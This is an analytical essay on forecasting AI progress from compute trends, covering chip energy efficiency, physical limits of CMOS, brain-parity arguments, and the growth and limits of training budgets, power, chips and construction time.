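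With the same overhead, an H100 delivers about 5.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule of facility energy. If a training run used 40% of the chips' peak speed while drawing full power, the figure would fall to 2.3 × 10^11, a sixth of the chip's peak efficiency. A constant ratio like this does not affect the growth rate, but it matters when a forecast compares chips with a fixed target, such as the brain. At 40% growth a year, a factor of six takes more than five years to make up.

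### From Koomey's law to AI chips

Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, is the observation that the energy efficiency of computing doubles at a steady rate. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the doubling time as about 1.57 years. One operation took about 100 joules in the 1940s and takes around a trillionth of a joule in modern AI chips. But according to figures that Ho and colleagues cite, the rate slowed from a doubling every 1.5 years (59% a year) between 1946 and 2000 to one every 2.7 years (29% a year) after that.

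AI chips have done better than the later rate. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds a doubling every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gave roughly 40% a year in late 2026. Individual chips show how uneven the progress has been:

| Nvidia chip | Year | Peak 16-bit FLOP per joule | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
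| P100 | 2016 | 7.1 × 10^10 | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 7.8 × 10^11 | 82% |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 34% |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.3 × 10^12 | 27% |
| B300 | 2025 | 2.0 × 10^12 | −10% |

The P100, A100 and B200 figures come from *To Store or To Regenerate?*. The B300 figure is based on the 8-bit speed and 1,100-watt rating that Del Sozzo and colleagues report, on the assumption that the chip is half as fast at 16 bits as at 8.

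Much of the early jump was a one-time gain from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Since 2020, 16-bit efficiency has grown about 30% a year or less, and the B300 improves on the B200 mainly in 4-bit arithmetic, where it performs 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. A forecast that requires 40% annual efficiency growth from here on therefore depends partly on AI developers moving to shorter number formats.

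Longer series give higher rates because they include the early jump. For the fastest Nvidia data-center GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed per watt grew 55.4% a year. Rated power rose only 8.6% a year, from 171 watts to 1,100. Memory bandwidth per watt, which matters for programs that spend most of their time fetching data, grew 19.4% a year.

In the same series, compute per dollar grew 37% a year. At that rate it would take 22 years to grow a thousandfold, while compute per watt would take 16, so assuming a fixed power supply gives an earlier date than assuming a fixed budget. But *To Store or To Regenerate?* reports almost equal growth rates, 45% for compute per watt and 43% for compute per dollar, and in Epoch AI's current figures compute per dollar grows slightly faster. The choice of dataset seems to matter more than the choice between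 a fixed budget and a fixed power supply.

### How far efficiency can rise

Ho and colleagues estimated the highest efficiency that processors could reach with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips. They considered three ways in which a chip loses energy: switching transistors, charging the wires between them, and current that leaks through transistors that are not switching. Leakage turned out to be negligible at the limit, which leaves

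energy per FLOP = (*q* × *n*) + (*c* × *l* × *w* × *V*²)

The first term is the energy lost per transistor switch, *q*, times the number of switches, *n*. The second is the energy needed to charge *w* wires of average length *l*, where *c* is the capacitance of a meter of wire (how much charge it holds per volt) and *V* is the voltage.

The lower bound for *q* starts from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature. Storing a bit reliably takes ten to a hundred times more. For *n*, the paper starts from a 4-bit multiplier circuit with about 300 transistors, of which about a tenth switch in each operation. That gives a minimum of 30 switches, and the upper bound of 3,000 allows for control circuits and other overhead. The voltage could fall from roughly 0.7 volts today to between 0.1 and 0.6, and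 the wires could shorten as transistors shrink.

A computer then drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each draw. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per joule. The energy of a multiplication rises roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the 16-bit limit is sixteen times lower, at 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule. This is 207 times the efficiency of the H100, and Ho and colleagues estimate a 50% chance that progress stops before that point.

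The estimate of the limit has a standard deviation of 0.7 powers of ten, or a factor of five, so the range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency grows 40% a year, chips would reach the central estimate in 2038, with a range of 2033 to 2043. The B200 is already 1.6 times as efficient as the H100.

Other estimates leave less room for improvement. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* puts the energy floor for CMOS at around 0.1 picojoules per operation, only about four times better than the B200. It cites Ho and colleagues among its sources for this floor, but their central estimate is equivalent to about 0.003 picojoules at 16 bits. Their limit does not apply to analog chips, chips that calculate inside the memory, or reversible designs, which recover most of the energy that ordinary transistors lose as heat.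 Engineers would have to change the basic design of processors to use any of these.

### From an energy limit to a limit on compute per dollar

Even if chips were free, their owner would still have to pay for electricity. A limit on FLOP per joule therefore also limits FLOP per dollar, unless energy becomes free as well. *GATE* uses this reasoning to set a ceiling on compute per dollar:

maximum FLOP per dollar = maximum FLOP per joule × joules per dollar

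The model uses Ho and colleagues' figure of 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule and assumes that electricity falls from $0.10 to $0.01 per kilowatt-hour, so that a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^8 joules. Multiplying these gives about 10^24 FLOP per dollar. Spreading this over an assumed hardware life of ten years gives a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar, with a range from 10^21 to 10^25. The ceiling is 100,000 times the starting value of 10^18, which is based on the H100.

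In *GATE*, compute per dollar starts growing more slowly long before it reaches the ceiling. The model multiplies the growth rate by the fraction of the distance still to go, measured in powers of ten, so growth is half as fast at the halfway point as it would otherwise be. If the underlying rate stayed at the model's initial 27.5% a year, this slowdown would lengthen the first half of the distance from 21 years to about 29.

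The default ceiling is probably too high for its starting value, because the limit of 5 × 10^15 is for 4-bit numbers while the H100's 10^15 FLOP/s is a 16-bit speed. Using the 16-bit limit would lower the ceiling to about 10^22, and also keeping electricity at $0.10 would lower it to 10^21, the bottom of *GATE*'s range. Compute per dollar would reach that level, a thousandfold gain over the H100, in 17 years at 49% a year.

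A ceiling of this kind rules out some fixed-budget forecasts. AI chips sold at the end of 2025 averaged about 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar, so even the default ceiling allows only another 36,000-fold gain. Simulating the electrical detail of a brain, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate takes 10^22 FLOP/s, would need a 114,000-fold gain to fit a $1 million budget, and far more to fit $1,000. Extending the price trend to 2055 or 2072 therefore predicts CMOS hardware that nobody could build at that price.

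### Electricity as a share of the cost

In 2023, energy was a minor expense. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 running at 700 watts for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the chip's $30,000 price.

The ratio of electricity cost to chip price has hardly changed. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts, so five years of electricity costs $4,400, or 11% of a $40,000 price. Applying Epoch AI's factor of 2.44 for the rest of the facility raises the bill to about $10,700, though the facility also adds to the cost of the hardware. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) also finds that energy costs are small relative to hardware costs, and argues that companies willing to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

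But the $10,700 electricity bill is larger than the B200's estimated production cost of $6,400. If competition pushed chip prices down toward production costs, energy would become a large share of total cost, and further gains in compute per dollar would depend more on compute per watt.

Power can also be hard to get even when it is cheap. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), chip designers now value performance per watt above performance per dollar of total cost of ownership, because it has become hard to secure enough electricity for new data centers.

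### Matching the brain at 20 watts

The brain-parity argument turns compute per watt into a date for human-level AI. The brain performs some amount of useful computing, *B*, on 20 watts. Evolution had good reason to save energy, so the argument takes *B* / 20 as a sign of how efficient hardware must become before it can support a mind like ours. If chips now perform *e* FLOP per joule and improve 40% a year, the wait is

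*t* = ln(*B* / (20 × *e*)) / ln(1.4)

*B* is hard to estimate. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating it in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. One method adds up the computing needed to reproduce the signals between neurons and the changes involved in learning, and gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

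The table compares three values from this range with the H100, counting from its release in 2022.

| Brain's computing | FLOP per joule at 20 watts | Gap from the H100 | Wait at 40% a year | Year of parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^12 | 3.6× | 4 years | 2026 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^13 | 36× | 11 years | 2033 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^15 | 3,600× | 24 years | None, if the limit is 207× |

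The range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s spans 27 years of progress. Nvidia's A100 passed the lowest value in 2020, but this did not produce human-level AI. At the central estimate of the efficiency limit for CMOS chips, 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, a chip running on 20 watts could never exceed about 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is below the highest value.

These results also depend on how precise the brain's operations are. Ho and colleagues note that 4-bit precision is in line with existing estimates for the brain. At 4 bits, the limit on 20 watts is about 9 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so the highest estimate misses it by only a few percent, well within the uncertainty. The gap for the middle estimate also shrinks. At 4-bit precision, the B300 is within a factor of four of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, a gap that 40% annual growth would close in about four years. Changing the number format alone moves the date by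 several years.

### Cannell's case for brain efficiency

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain's efficiency matters for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and for what happens afterward. If the brain falls short of the practical physical limits by a factor of a million, hardware could match it long before progress in chips runs out, and could then improve another millionfold. Cannell estimates that this further improvement would take perhaps two decades at current rates, which AI systems doing the research might shorten considerably. If the brain is already close to the limits, AGI becomes feasible only near the end of hardware progress, with little room for a sudden leap beyond human ability.

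Cannell thinks that the brain's energy efficiency is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size. One reason is that both brains and chips consist mostly of wiring, and sending a bit down a wire takes a minimum amount of energy that grows with the wire's length. He estimates that the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and that the calculations at the synapses, the connections between neurons, need about as much again. The whole brain uses 10 watts by his figures, not far above these minimums.

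Yudkowsky gives a very different number in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He estimates that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, because neurons must pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after every signal. Much of the disagreement is about which limit to use. Cannell objects that the simplest form of Landauer's limit applies only to a device that makes errors half the time, so he adds the energy needed for reliable switching and for wires. Ho and colleagues make both adjustments too. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it is about 6 times below their limit at 16-bit precision and 94 times below it at 4-bit. These gaps are much closer to Cannell's view than to Yudkowsky's, but both would be a hundred times larger if the brain performed only 10^13 FLOP/s.

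The essay also shows that comparing peak speeds can mislead. A 2021 GPU had enough raw speed to run a brain-sized network at the brain's pace, but less than a thousandth of the required memory. Cannell calculates that reading all the connection strengths from the GPU's memory 100 times a second would take about 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids almost all of this traffic by storing each strength at the synapse that uses it. About 1,000 GPUs could hold the network in memory and run roughly 1,000 copies of it at once. This would lower the energy per copy, but running even one copy this way would require buying all 1,000 GPUs.

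### Why a machine does not need to match the brain

A machine less efficient than the brain can compensate by drawing more power. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, one H100 supplies it at 700 watts instead of the brain's 20, using about $600 of electricity a year. Even the highest estimate in the table, 10^17 FLOP/s, takes 100 H100s drawing 70 kilowatts, or $7 of electricity an hour. The chips would cost $3 million, or $68 an hour over five years, so the obstacle is their price. Developers already scale up this way. Epoch AI finds that the power used to train leading models has grown mainly because developers use more GPUs, while the power drawn by each GPU has risen only a few percent a year.

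Cannell has largely accepted this point for the first human-level machines. He agreed with a critic that using 1,000 times as much energy as the brain would not rule out an AI system, while using a billion times as much would. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost $2 an hour in the first case and $2 million an hour in the second. He regards missing knowledge as the main obstacle to early AGI, and thinks energy efficiency matters more for how fast AI can improve after that and what kind of hardware it will run on. His position is reasonable, but it means that brain parity is no longer a way to date the arrival of AGI.

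In his dialogue, Yudkowsky asks whether AGI should arrive once technology can supply computers with 20 watts, the power a brain uses. The idea is absurd because brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they use computing just as differently, and that a forecast based on matching the brain's operations looks more sensible only because people know less about how brains and chips compute than about how they use energy. He writes that an argument from comparable resource use "Proves Too Much," since it would also support the 20-watt forecast.

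The brain-parity argument is less crude than the version Yudkowsky mocks, since it compares computing per unit of energy rather than energy alone. But computing and energy are both poor guides, and their ratio isn't a good one either. A data center also doesn't have to run on the brain's 20 watts. The comparison is more useful for Cannell's other question, how much room for improvement remains, because brains and chips are subject to the same physics.

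### Where the power supply really is fixed

A machine that has to carry its own battery or get rid of heat without large fans can't simply draw more power. At the B200's peak efficiency, a robot that needed 10^15 FLOP/s on board would use 440 watts for computing. A one-kilowatt-hour battery would last little more than two hours, before counting the motors. At 20 watts, the same battery would last 50 hours. Compute per watt therefore determines when such a robot becomes practical, and cutting 440 watts to 44 would take almost seven years if efficiency improved 40% a year. A robot can avoid the limit by sending the work to a data center, as long as it has a reliable connection and can wait for the answer.

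*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) measures progress in running models on local devices instead of in data centers. It divides a model's accuracy on a set of tasks by the energy it uses, and finds an 18-fold improvement over 16 months. Better models contributed a factor of about 3 and better chips a factor of 5.9. When the paper divides accuracy by power instead, chips contribute a factor of only 1.7. Newer chips also finish each task sooner, which saves energy but does not lower the power they draw while working. Energy per task determines how long a phone's battery lasts, and power determines how hot the phone gets.

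Data centers get the same gains from better models, and their large chips remain considerably more efficient than local ones on the same tasks. A data center's grid connection can also cap its power supply for several years. During that time, replacing old chips with ones that are 40% more efficient gives its owner 40% more computing, regardless of budget.

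## The largest training budget and how long it can grow

If neither money nor power is fixed, a forecast depends on how fast developers raise their training budgets and when they have to stop. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4× a year since 2010 and that most of this growth came from higher spending. A wrong assumption about future budgets can therefore change a forecast more than a wrong assumption about future chips.

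### Four sums called "training cost"

The largest training budget is the money spent on computing for the most expensive training run of its time. Developers use their chips for years and for many purposes, so analysts usually count an amortized cost. They spread the hardware's price over its working life, count the share used up by the run, and add the cost of energy. Epoch AI counts only the final run, which produces the released model. Staff costs are separate and make up 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

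Writers also use "training cost" for the price of the whole cluster of chips, for all of a company's research computing, or for its entire computing bill. OpenAI's spending in 2024 shows how much these sums differ. Epoch AI estimates that the company trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of these ranges gives about $390 million. A 2025 forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, puts the price of a large H100 cluster at about $45,000 per chip, including servers, networking and buildings. At that price, a cluster in the middle of Epoch AI's size range would cost about $2.8 billion.

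| What the figure counts | OpenAI, 2024 | Multiple of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run of GPT-4.5, at rental prices | $0.39 billion | 1 |
| Purchase of a cluster that size | $2.8 billion | 7 |
| All computing for research and development | $5 billion | 13 |
| All computing, including serving users | $6.8 billion | 17 |

The last two figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, so they are partly projections. Other developers also use most of their research computing for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI finds that final runs took 9.6% of research and development computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. Experiments account for much of the remainder.

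A company's spending on computing can rise while the compute used in its largest training run falls. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, while its spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. A forecaster who assumed that the largest run grows with the computing bill would have wrongly predicted a larger run that year.

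### The 2018 trend and its critics

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez brought the measure into wide use with the OpenAI blog post *AI and Compute* (2018). They plotted the largest training runs since 2012 and found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months, or about 11.5× a year. Chips were improving far more slowly, so most of the increase had to come from using more chips for longer. Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could last several more years, because the hardware for the largest runs cost only millions of dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

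Ryan Carey replied within months in *Interpreting AI Compute Trends* (2018), written for AI Impacts. He argued that experiments would soon become unaffordable at that pace, and that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years (until about 2022 to 2028) unless AI drastically reshaped the economy. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made a similar case in a 2022 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also called *AI and Compute*. They calculated that by 2026 a training run on the trend line would cost as much as the US gross domestic product (GDP). They expected the trend to break within a few years at most and suspected that it had already begun to.

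The trend did break. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, used 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If training compute had kept growing 11.5× a year from there, the largest run would have reached about 8 × 10^28 FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Grok 4 used about 1/170 of that. Budgets still rose. In Epoch AI's data, the computing cost of the largest models went from $2 million for GPT-3 to $40 million for GPT-4 and $500 million for Grok 4, in 2023 dollars.

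The critics were right about the rate, and a reader could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from them. When growth slows, the budget also takes longer to reach whatever ceiling exists. If *B* is today's budget, *B*_max the most anyone will pay and *h* the yearly growth factor of spending, the time left is

*t* = ln(*B*_max / *B*) / ln(*h*)

Suppose spending on a training run starts at GPT-3's level and has a ceiling of $200 billion. If compute grows 11.5× a year and compute per dollar improves 1.4× a year, spending has to grow 8.2× a year and reaches the ceiling in late 2025. If spending grows 2.9× a year, as the three models above imply, it reaches the ceiling in 2031.

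### Budget growth of 2.4× or 3.5× a year

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the amortized cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. On that trend, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's dashboard now gives 3.5× a year, which is above the earlier interval.

Epoch AI's dashboard does not explain the change, so any explanation is partly a guess. Most likely, the two figures cover different models and years. The earlier series starts in 2016 and includes vision and game-playing systems as well as language models. The dashboard's compute trend covers only frontier language models since 2020, whose compute has grown 5× a year. The earlier check of the spending identity showed that this growth fits the higher figure.

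The growth rates calculated from individual models fall in between. Training cost grew 2.9× a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 3.0× a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Three data points are too few to establish the rate, and forecasts depend heavily on it. If costs grow from Grok 4's $500 million, the largest run of mid-2030 would cost $40 billion at 2.4× a year, about $100 billion at 2.9× and over $260 billion at 3.5×.

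### The machines that the budgets buy

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. The purchase cost of the hardware grew 1.9× a year and power grew 2.0×. Performance at 16 bits grew 2.5× a year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6×. Performance per watt grew 1.34× a year.

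Hardware cost therefore grew more slowly than the cost of training runs, which rose 2.4× a year. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to longer training runs, which use up more of a cluster's life, and to rising staff costs. Longer runs are enough to explain it, since run length grew 1.4× a year and hardware cost 1.9×, which multiply to 2.7×. Including staff costs seems to be a mistake, because the 2.4× figure covers only hardware and energy.

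The data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the cost estimates could be off by a factor of three. The data also mix government machines with company ones, whose performance grew faster, at 2.7× a year. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, needed 300 megawatts of power and had hardware costing $7 billion. If the overall trends continued from there, the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, need 9 gigawatts and have hardware costing $200 billion.

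Late 2026 allows an early check. The table gives computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a system's speed.

| | Projected, June 2026 | Projected, June 2027 | Largest site, November 2026 | Projected, June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 1 million | 1.5 million | 20 million |
| Power | 600 megawatts | 1 gigawatt | 1.04 gigawatts | 9 gigawatts |
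| Hardware cost | $14 billion | $25 billion | – | $200 billion |

Colossus 2 in Memphis has the most computing capacity of any site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic as the largest by power. The New Carlisle figure counts only computing equipment, while the projections include cooling, so the true lead over the projection is somewhat larger. The largest sites are more than half a year ahead of the trend, and the lead may persist. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (3.3× a year), and Meta plans a site with 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

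A larger cluster does not always mean a larger training run. From 2019 to 2025, the biggest company-owned supercomputers had about ten times the performance that the largest runs required. Developers could have trained much bigger models on existing machines if they had been willing to use a whole machine for one run.

### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. Its computing figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which starts from the supply of chips and works toward the budget, the reverse of the usual order.

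He expects chips to provide 1.35× as much compute per unit of area each year, and factories to produce 1.65× as much chip area. Together, these increase the world's AI compute about 2.25× a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The leading company's share of that total grows 1.5× a year, so its compute grows 3.4×. Its spending grows more slowly than its compute because each dollar buys more compute every year. It rises from $6 billion in 2024 to $16 billion in 2025, $40 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027.

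| | Forecast, April 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold, perhaps 16 million running |
| Leading company's computing bill, 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's computing bill, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
| Largest training run by mid-2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |

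The outcomes for compute and spending come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Dean's spending forecast was very accurate, though a little low for 2026. His forecast of the training run was twice the actual size, and he expected another fourfold increase by February 2026. No public estimate yet shows a run that large, but developers now disclose so little that one may have gone unnoticed. These errors are consistent with his warning that his forecasts of total supply were better informed than his forecast of how a company divides its compute.

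In Dean's scenario for 2027, the share of compute used for training runs falls from 40% to 20% as the company turns to automated research, experiments and generating training data. The training budget therefore grows much less than the total bill, which more than doubles.

### Money and revenue

The leading developers have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Starting from 20%, their share would double within two and a half years and reach about 80% in five.

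After that they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. Continued growth of 4× a year would then require AI capital spending to more than double every year, even as chips get cheaper. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Four doublings would take it to about 15% of today's output, which only an economy already transformed by AI could afford.

Signs of strain are appearing well before that point. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The Information argues that capital is replacing chips as the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that meeting demand would take nearly $7 trillion of investment by 2030. Spread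 over five years, however, $7 trillion is $1.4 trillion a year, less than 50% more than the industry spends now.

Lending for Anthropic's expansion is the best evidence against a near-term shortage of money. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since committed. About $34.5 billion pays for over a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic, and $15.2 billion pays for five data centers. Lenders arranged much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue surged.

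Most of the lenders did not rely on Anthropic alone. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google supports the data center leases. The largest group of lenders with Broadcom's protection accepted 5.75% interest. Those without it, who also get repaid last, lent $4.5 billion at 8.5%. Both guarantors profit from selling more TPU systems, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt them and the borrower at the same time.

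Revenue growth has supported the lenders' bet so far. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The loans show that a developer can borrow several times its yearly revenue for computing it will use over many years, but not that anyone would lend $200 billion for one machine. A lack of money seems more likely to slow the growth of training budgets around 2029 or 2030 than in the next two years.

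### Electricity

A typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI. If its owner spreads the construction cost evenly over five years, it comes to $7.6 billion a year, and running costs are about a tenth of the annual total. If the price of electricity doubled, that total would rise by no more than 11%.

Even so, a shortage of power can stop growth. A site cannot run more chips than its power connection and cooling can support, however cheap the electricity is. Once the connection is full, another billion dollars of chips adds no computing capacity unless the new chips do more computing per watt than the old ones. The price of electricity reflects the cost of using power that is already available, so it is a poor guide to how many years a utility needs to supply another gigawatt.

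Pilz and colleagues expect power to become the main limit on AI supercomputers for this reason. Their projected system for 2030 would draw as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce, which is more than any existing industrial site uses.

The strongest reply is that, because power is such a small share of the cost, a developer can afford to pay far more than the market price to get it sooner, for instance from its own gas turbines. In the example above, tripling the price of electricity would add at most $1.8 billion a year, while a finished site that stands idle for three months loses about $1.9 billion of its value. The owner should therefore pay triple for a year rather than wait three months for a cheaper connection. Epoch AI has used a similar argument to conclude that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

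Recent construction supports the reply. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, faster than the trend in the supercomputer data. If that rate continued from New Carlisle's 1.04 gigawatts, the largest site would pass 9 gigawatts in mid-2029, a year earlier than projected.

Developers can also split a training run across sites. Google reportedly did so for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. The limit would then be a company's total power supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's supply rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects to pass 10 gigawatts in 2027. Power has clearly shaped where developers build, but there is little sign yet that it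 has slowed the largest ones.

### Chips and memory

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, slower than during the 2023 surge, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The largest training runs have grown by twice that factor each year, so their share of the world's supply doubles annually.

The world's sixteen million H100-equivalents, running for a year at 40% of peak speed, would perform about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, and training Grok 4 took only 0.25% of that. If this share doubled every year from the end of 2025, a single run would need 10% of the world's AI compute in early 2031. The share would probably reach its limit sooner, because no developer controls all the chips. OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, for research and customers combined.

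Chip production is limited mostly by the parts around the processor. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor) and advanced packaging (the step that joins the two). Memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

Dean had predicted both bottlenecks. He estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, so processor production had plenty of room to grow. AI could take over factory capacity that other products had used or that stood idle, but only once. He estimated that this capacity would run out after 2027, and chip production would then grow about 1.25× a year instead of 1.65×. With chips improving 1.35× a year, the world's new compute would grow only 1.7× a year, however much buyers offered.

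Chip production has so far kept up with the overall trend. The total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, while the number of chips rose 65%. Pilz and colleagues estimate that between 7 million and 144 million AI chips will be produced in 2030, so their 2-million-chip machine would need between 1% and 27% of that year's production. The wide range is reasonable, because little is known about memory and factory capacity that far ahead. Even the lowest estimate would be enough for one such machine, and other buyers would run short of chips first.

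### Construction time

Larger investments also take longer to carry out. Epoch AI estimates the wait at each scale:

| Compute investment | What the developer waits for | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of GPUs | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or a power plant | 2–3 years |
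| $30 billion | An upgraded chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in spending adds roughly a year to the wait between investment decisions. This slows growth because investors would rather not commit a trillion dollars at once when they cannot predict the returns. They fund one step, wait until the new models earn money, and then decide on the next, so longer steps mean fewer decisions. OpenAI had perhaps $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2× a year. If that growth continued, the total would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but the longer waits delay this to about 2035.

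The argument for a five-year effect assumes that investors wait for results before they pay for the next step, but they often haven't. Anthropic's lenders committed billions based on expected revenue. OpenAI's computing bill was set to triple in 2026, well above the 2.2× in the estimate, and Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's has been growing 4× a year.

Construction can also go faster than the table suggests. xAI finished the first stage of Colossus in 122 days. A gigawatt site takes about two years on average, although Epoch AI finds a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction. Developers open large sites one building at a time, so they can use the first buildings before the last is finished. Building a new chip factory takes the longest, and the industry has not yet had to depend on one. Spending in 2026 is therefore evidence about the shorter waits in the table, but not about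 the four or five years for a chip factory, which would matter most around 2030.

### When the budget stops growing

*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing power of OpenAI's training systems would grow 3.55× a year from 2022 to 2026. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100 chips, and its site in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with around 160 times the computing power. On the same trend, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The paper treats the 2028 system as just about possible, but the 2030 system as possible only if AI has become vastly more profitable.

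If spending levels off at $140 billion, compute can grow only as fast as compute per dollar, which according to the post grows 1.4× a year. Compute would increase 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Commenters on the post questioned the 1.4× rate. One suggested 1.56× a year, partly because slower demand would force Nvidia to cut its profit margins. That rate would shorten the 22 years to 17. The reply was that removing the avoidable margin would give a one-time saving of less than three years. Epoch AI's current rate of 1.49× gives 19 years. All three estimates are closer to one another than to six years.

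The date when growth stops matters far more. Take the hypothetical capability from the first section, which needs 1,000 times the compute of today's largest run. Training compute grows 5× a year until the budget stops growing and 1.49× a year afterward. If the budget grows for another *n* years, the wait is

*t* = *n* + (ln(1,000) − *n* × ln(5)) / ln(1.49)

| Budget stops growing at the end of | Years to reach the threshold, from late 2026 | Crossing date |
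|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 17.3 | 2044 |
| 2027 | 14.3 | 2041 |
| 2028 | 11.3 | 2038 |
| 2029 | 8.2 | 2035 |
| 2030 | 5.2 | 2032 |
| Never | 4.3 | 2031 |

Each extra year of budget growth makes the capability arrive three years earlier. A forecaster who is unsure whether spending will level off in 2028 or 2030 is therefore unsure by six years about when the capability will arrive, even if the threshold is known. If the threshold is ten times higher and spending levels off in 2028, the date moves to 2044. Forecasts of this type tend to put much of their probability in the next few years and spread the rest over decades, because a capability that does not arrive before spending levels off may take a very long time.

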